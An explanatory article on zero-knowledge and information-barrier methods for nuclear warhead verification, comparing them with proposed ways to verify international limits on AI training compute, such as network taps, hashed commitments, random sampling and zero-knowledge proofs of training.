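Several newer designs eliminate preloaded detectors. In *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, Goldston, Glaser and colleagues propose splitting the output of one neutron source into two beams. One beam passes through the inspected item and makes an image on a scintillator. The other travels unobstructed to a second scintillator, and the host covers the back of that scintillator with a printed complement of the expected image. A half-silvered mirror adds the two images, and a camera records only the sum.

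This arrangement should also solve the problem of the wrong dose. If the source has strength *S* and a fraction *f* of the neutrons gets through the item at some point, the print should let through the fraction 1 − *f* of the light at the same point:

*S* × *f* + *S* × (1 − *f*) = *S*

For any value of *S*, the sum is the same everywhere, so a weak source dims the whole picture evenly. But alignment still matters, and the print is as secret as the preload was. A team that includes Goldston has worked on a similar system with a physical mask on the scintillator. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* (Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) describes that system.

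In another version by Goldston and colleagues, the second beam goes through the reference warhead, so the host no longer has to prepare a secret complement. A light sensor views the two images through opposite sides of a rotating mask, and identical images give a steady signal.

The rotating mask comes from CONFIDANTE, an imager Peter Marleau and others developed at Sandia. Marleau objected to the preload because the host has to keep it, and the detectors that hold it, away from the inspector. "It becomes difficult to trust its authenticity," he said in Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. CONFIDANTE needs no beam because it uses neutrons the items emit on their own. The two items stand on opposite sides of a single detector, which sits inside a mask. The mask's pattern is antisymmetric, so each opening is opposite a solid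 section. As the mask turns, identical items produce a constant count.

Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested the protocol in twenty laboratory trials, described in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. An alarm went off if a count crossed an upper or lower limit, and for items that differed, the alarm rates matched predictions. Hiding the counts from the inspector protects the host if the items are misaligned, but it also reintroduces a simple information barrier.

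The Sandia team has since tested its equipment on far more realistic objects than Princeton's cubes. Marleau (2025), in *COnfirmation using Gamma-ray Non-Imaging Zero-knowledge ANti-mask Time-encoding*, describes measurements at the Pantex plant that August on two assemblies built like nuclear explosives, but without the high explosives and electrical parts. CONFIDANTE and a gamma-ray version both demonstrated a match and a mismatch. The match may have combined two measurements of one object, which was the plan if Pantex could not supply an identical pair.

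Researchers at MIT have concentrated on isotopes. Their newer method uses slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs strongly at its own set of energies, called resonances. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), they used molybdenum and tungsten in place of uranium and plutonium, which they did not have.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, then used the method to distinguish highly enriched from depleted uranium. Their circuit has about 500 simple analog parts and counts neutrons only in two agreed energy ranges. A uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam also changes the counts, so the inspector cannot work out what the item contains. A practical drawback of the method is that the hydrogen-rich parts of a weapon block most slow neutrons,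 so the 2019 design assumed that the host would first remove the plutonium core.

### Tools that reveal less about warheads and their storage

One of the information barriers Glaser's group has built runs on a MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only a few thousand transistors. Glaser argues that such a chip is too simple to hide a useful backdoor, and that nobody making chips forty years ago would have planted one for a future inspection. The inspector would still have to be sure that the chip is that old.

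Another approach avoids measuring warheads. The inspector accepts as a weapon anything the host declares to be one, and uses a simple gamma-ray detector to confirm that other containers hold no weapons. The group demonstrated this in March 2023 at a former military site in Switzerland. Such absence tests suit a cap on the total number of weapons, since a host that declares a fake only uses up part of its allowance. They would not work by themselves for verifying dismantlement, because a dismantled fake would count as a destroyed weapon.

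Some of the group's tools protect information about where weapons are. The host keeps a "buddy tag" next to each declared item, with sensors that detect whether anyone has moved the tag. When inspectors arrive at a site at short notice, the host must show one tag for every item there. It cannot bring in spare tags from elsewhere without the sensors detecting the movement, so inspectors can check the total without a list of locations.

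Hashed declarations similarly limit what a host reveals in its records. The host publishes a commitment for each item, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the content of the item's record without revealing it. Before an inspection, the host discloses only the entries for that site, so the rest of the list reveals only the number of items.

Glaser's group worked with the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany on a way to monitor stored items without sending in an inspector. Radio waves bounce around the storage room and off an array of mirrors, producing a fingerprint that changes if an object moves by a few millimeters. The inspector can check remotely that nothing has changed since the previous measurement.

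For inspections that require searching a building, the group has proposed using a robot that looks for radioactive sources without recording the layout of the site, so the host has no floor plan to erase afterward. The researchers tested the method in simulations and then with a small robot carrying radiation detectors.

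## Why the work is compared with checking limits on AI

Verifying an international limit on AI would raise a problem much like that of verifying warheads. Suppose several states agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. A developer would have to show that it had kept to the cap, and the best evidence would be a full record of what its chips did. That record would expose the developer's code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. A rival who copied the weights could run the model.

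In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list other rules that states might want, such as regular safety tests or a halt in work on a model that poses unmanageable risks. They argue that much of the checking would be the same whatever the rule, because the inspector first has to establish which models, data and code the chips used.

Governments currently rely on AI developers to report truthfully how much computation they use in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, but developers report their own figures, as Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

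### Who draws the comparison

People who write about AI agreements often cite nuclear verification, but they usually mean existing treaties and inspections, not the Princeton protocol. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied non-proliferation agreements, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of satellite images as a precedent for finding data centers. Baker and colleagues adapted the agency's practice of checking that a state's declarations are correct and complete. Neither they nor Peigné and colleagues cite the 2014 *Nature* paper.

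The closest link to Glaser's work is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to the paper, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with the simplest chips. The paper links to the Princeton group's page on information barriers and treats two other barriers, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for examining AI records. It does not cite the 2014 paper either, so its direct link is to information barriers, the approach that the zero-knowledge protocol was meant to replace.

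Glaser and Barak do not appear to have published the comparison themselves, although Barak now works at OpenAI. Direct citations are few, and the comparison rests mainly on how similar the two problems are.

### How the parts correspond

| | Warhead inspection | Check on an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show compliance | The host | The developer or its government |
| What must stay secret | The warhead's design | Weights, code and training data |
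| What that party fixes in advance | The preloads | Commitments to records of the work |
| What the inspector then chooses | Which detectors go with which item | Which records to check |
| What is hard to trust | Electronics in the measuring equipment | Chips that do or check the work |

The most useful similarity is the order of events. The host prepares its preloads before it knows where the inspector will use them. A developer would likewise publish commitments to its records, much like the hashed declarations of warheads, before the inspector chose which to check. A developer that wanted to lie would have to decide which records to falsify without knowing which ones the inspector would check.

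For example, suppose a developer commits to a million records and 1% of them are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of picking a true record. If every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same 300 checks would work almost equally well for a billion records. Cankaya relies on this to keep the cost down, since the number of checks does not have to grow with the number of chips. But the inspector needs more checks if false records are rarer. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 to get back to 95%. The original 95% chance also falls to 78% if a check exposes a false record only half the time.

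Sampling is therefore much worse than the warhead test at catching a single fake. In the example from Philippe and colleagues, every item is tested, so a host with one spoof among ten items goes undetected in a round at most 19% of the time. If one record in a million were false, it would go undetected in 300 checks 99.97% of the time. Sampling is acceptable only if a serious violation requires many false records, as a large hidden training run probably would.

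Cankaya also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Such a state has reason not to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is greater than what it expects to gain.

### Re-running the work in a sealed facility

Cankaya proposes attaching network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, to the links into and out of groups of AI servers. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes, which serve as the commitments. The developer keeps the traffic itself and a list of what it contains, such as a request to a model and the model's answer.

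Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data center, where at least three separate computers receive the same input, including one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and looks for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model. A result leaves the facility only if their results match. If the computers find no violations, the result needs to include only the hashes the inspector picked.

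This arrangement does not require a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible between rival states. One reason is that a chip's dopants can be secretly altered, a kind of tampering Glaser's group had reviewed in 2014. Both sides must inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibers. Like bubble detectors, these parts have no circuits in which to hide a Trojan.

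In other ways, the design is closer to an information barrier than to the Princeton protocol, because machines do examine the secret data. A dishonest computer could also leak one bit of information about that data to its owner by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would have to limit how many such disagreements they tolerate.

The repeated calculation must also give exactly the same answer as the original. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips process together, so the developer has to record all three. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay for a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

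The whole system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it yet. The plan assumes that guards and sensors watch the data centers continuously, and that developers cannot get much data past the taps through radio signals or power lines.

### Proving that training followed the rules

Cankaya's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof of the calculation, which would make the sealed facility unnecessary. Peigné and colleagues have worked out how such proofs could cover training. Before training starts, the developer commits to the procedure, the data and the initial weights. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between machines.

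The inspector then chooses a training step and a random sample of the numbers it produced. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results privately into a checking program. The program compares these results with the hashes and repeats the sampled arithmetic. The system then produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The inspector sees only this proof, which is about 200 kilobytes.

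Sampling 4,605 numbers would leave a developer who had falsified at least 1% of a set of results with about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of escaping detection. The proofs can also include a running total of operations, so a developer who exceeded the agreed cap could no longer produce a valid proof.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would go toward making the chips give repeatable results. They put the separate cost of producing the proofs at a fraction of a percent of the training budget. By their figures, proving one sampled step would take 1,024 graphics processors about seven hours, so the inspector could challenge only a small share of the steps.

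The proposal's estimate for a working proof of concept is about 36 months. It would cover only dense pre-training, the first stage of training for models that use all their parameters on every piece of text. Many leading models use only some of their parameters at a time, and developers train them further with reinforcement learning. The proposal does not yet cover either.

The biggest technical risk is in proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. If such a proof is impossible, Peigné and colleagues would have to redesign the protocol. They also expect roughly 100 to 1,000 random hardware errors in a run of this size, and a cheater might disguise deliberate changes as errors.

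A proof about the finished model takes less computation. With the system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer proves that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on texts the inspector chooses. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a time of 131 seconds for the main operations of one such test on a model with 13 billion parameters. The time does not depend on how long training lasted. But a score does not reveal how much compute the developer used, so this proof could not enforce a cap by itself.

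### What the proofs cost now

Baker and colleagues were far more pessimistic, estimating that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computation required by 500,000. Peigné and colleagues present this as the overhead for training a model, but it is for inference, or running a finished model.

It also appears to contain a mistake. Baker and colleagues started with a proof that took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and assumed that it covered one token, a word or part of a word. A benchmark of ordinary inference on the same type of chip gave 668 tokens per second, and 803 × 668 is about 536,000. However, Xia and colleagues and Cankaya both report that the 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens. The corrected overhead is:

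803 × 668 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 262

Even this figure is rough, because a chip may process 2,048 tokens of existing text faster than the benchmark rate. For one step of fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model), Xia and colleagues give an overhead of about 1,000. An overhead in the hundreds or thousands therefore seems more realistic than half a million. Proofs are also getting faster. A commercial system called Attestable can prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, about twenty times the speed of the 803-second proof, though on a newer chip.

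Proving every answer would still take a great deal of computation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the overhead for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and none of the four vendors it covers offers such proofs. Proving only a sample of answers would take much less. Cankaya considers 200,000 processors running a 13-billion-parameter model, with 100 of them set aside to produce proofs that take 803 seconds each. Those 100 would complete nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If all of the proofs passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules.

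### Where the comparison fails

Checking a rule on AI is easier in some respects than verifying a warhead. The Princeton protocol compares an object with a reference warhead. An AI rule concerns what a computation did, so the inspector can have the computation repeated or its arithmetic checked without needing anything like that reference. Digital checks also avoid measurement noise and are easier to repeat.

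A correct computation may still break a rule. Counting operations is straightforward, but deciding whether a model helped someone commit fraud can require judgment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied computations that depend on an outside source, such as human judgment or a physical experiment. They proved, in a standard idealized model of cryptography, that no zero-knowledge proof system can cover all such computations. One can if the source signs each answer cryptographically. An inspector could then rely on signed verdicts from human evaluators, but would have to trust the evaluators.

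Another difficulty is that mathematical proofs apply directly to computations, not to physical objects such as warheads and chips. A developer could invent a consistent record of a permitted training run while its chips did something else. Peigné and colleagues include network taps for this reason. The inspector then has to know that the taps are genuine and that no cable bypasses them, which is much like the chain-of-custody problem for warheads.

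It would also help to show that a data center is not training an advanced model at all. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes doing this by checking that the data center's work is split into separate compartments. Running finished models naturally divides this way, but training a frontier model cannot. An inspector could check for the compartments without seeing confidential information. This resembles the absence tests by Glaser's group.

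None of these methods can find undeclared warheads or chips. In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objected that the design fails if a state can build data centers the inspector doesn't know about. The person who replied agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of scope, calling the solutions "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped."

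Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for hidden data centers through satellite images, electricity use and customs records. They also describe how a state could evade each of these methods, by building underground, putting a data center inside a power plant, or using older chips.

### How encouraging the nuclear record is

Baker found the record encouraging. The strongest verification system in each of the three groups of treaties had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably by missing undeclared nuclear sites. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

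Baker concluded that the main foreseeable problems of checking AI chips could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. This would require secure, affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and a limited system that states could later expand quickly. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology.

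The nuclear successes are good evidence that rivals will accept intrusive inspections when the stakes are high enough. No treaty has used a zero-knowledge method, however, so these successes don't show that such methods would work.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful. It argues that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but no similar method can detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to any rule about how a model will behave, but a much weaker one to a cap on compute, because an inspector can count operations without predicting what the model will do.

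The hardware is a problem for either kind of rule. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could get around checks built into chips or attached to them. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.
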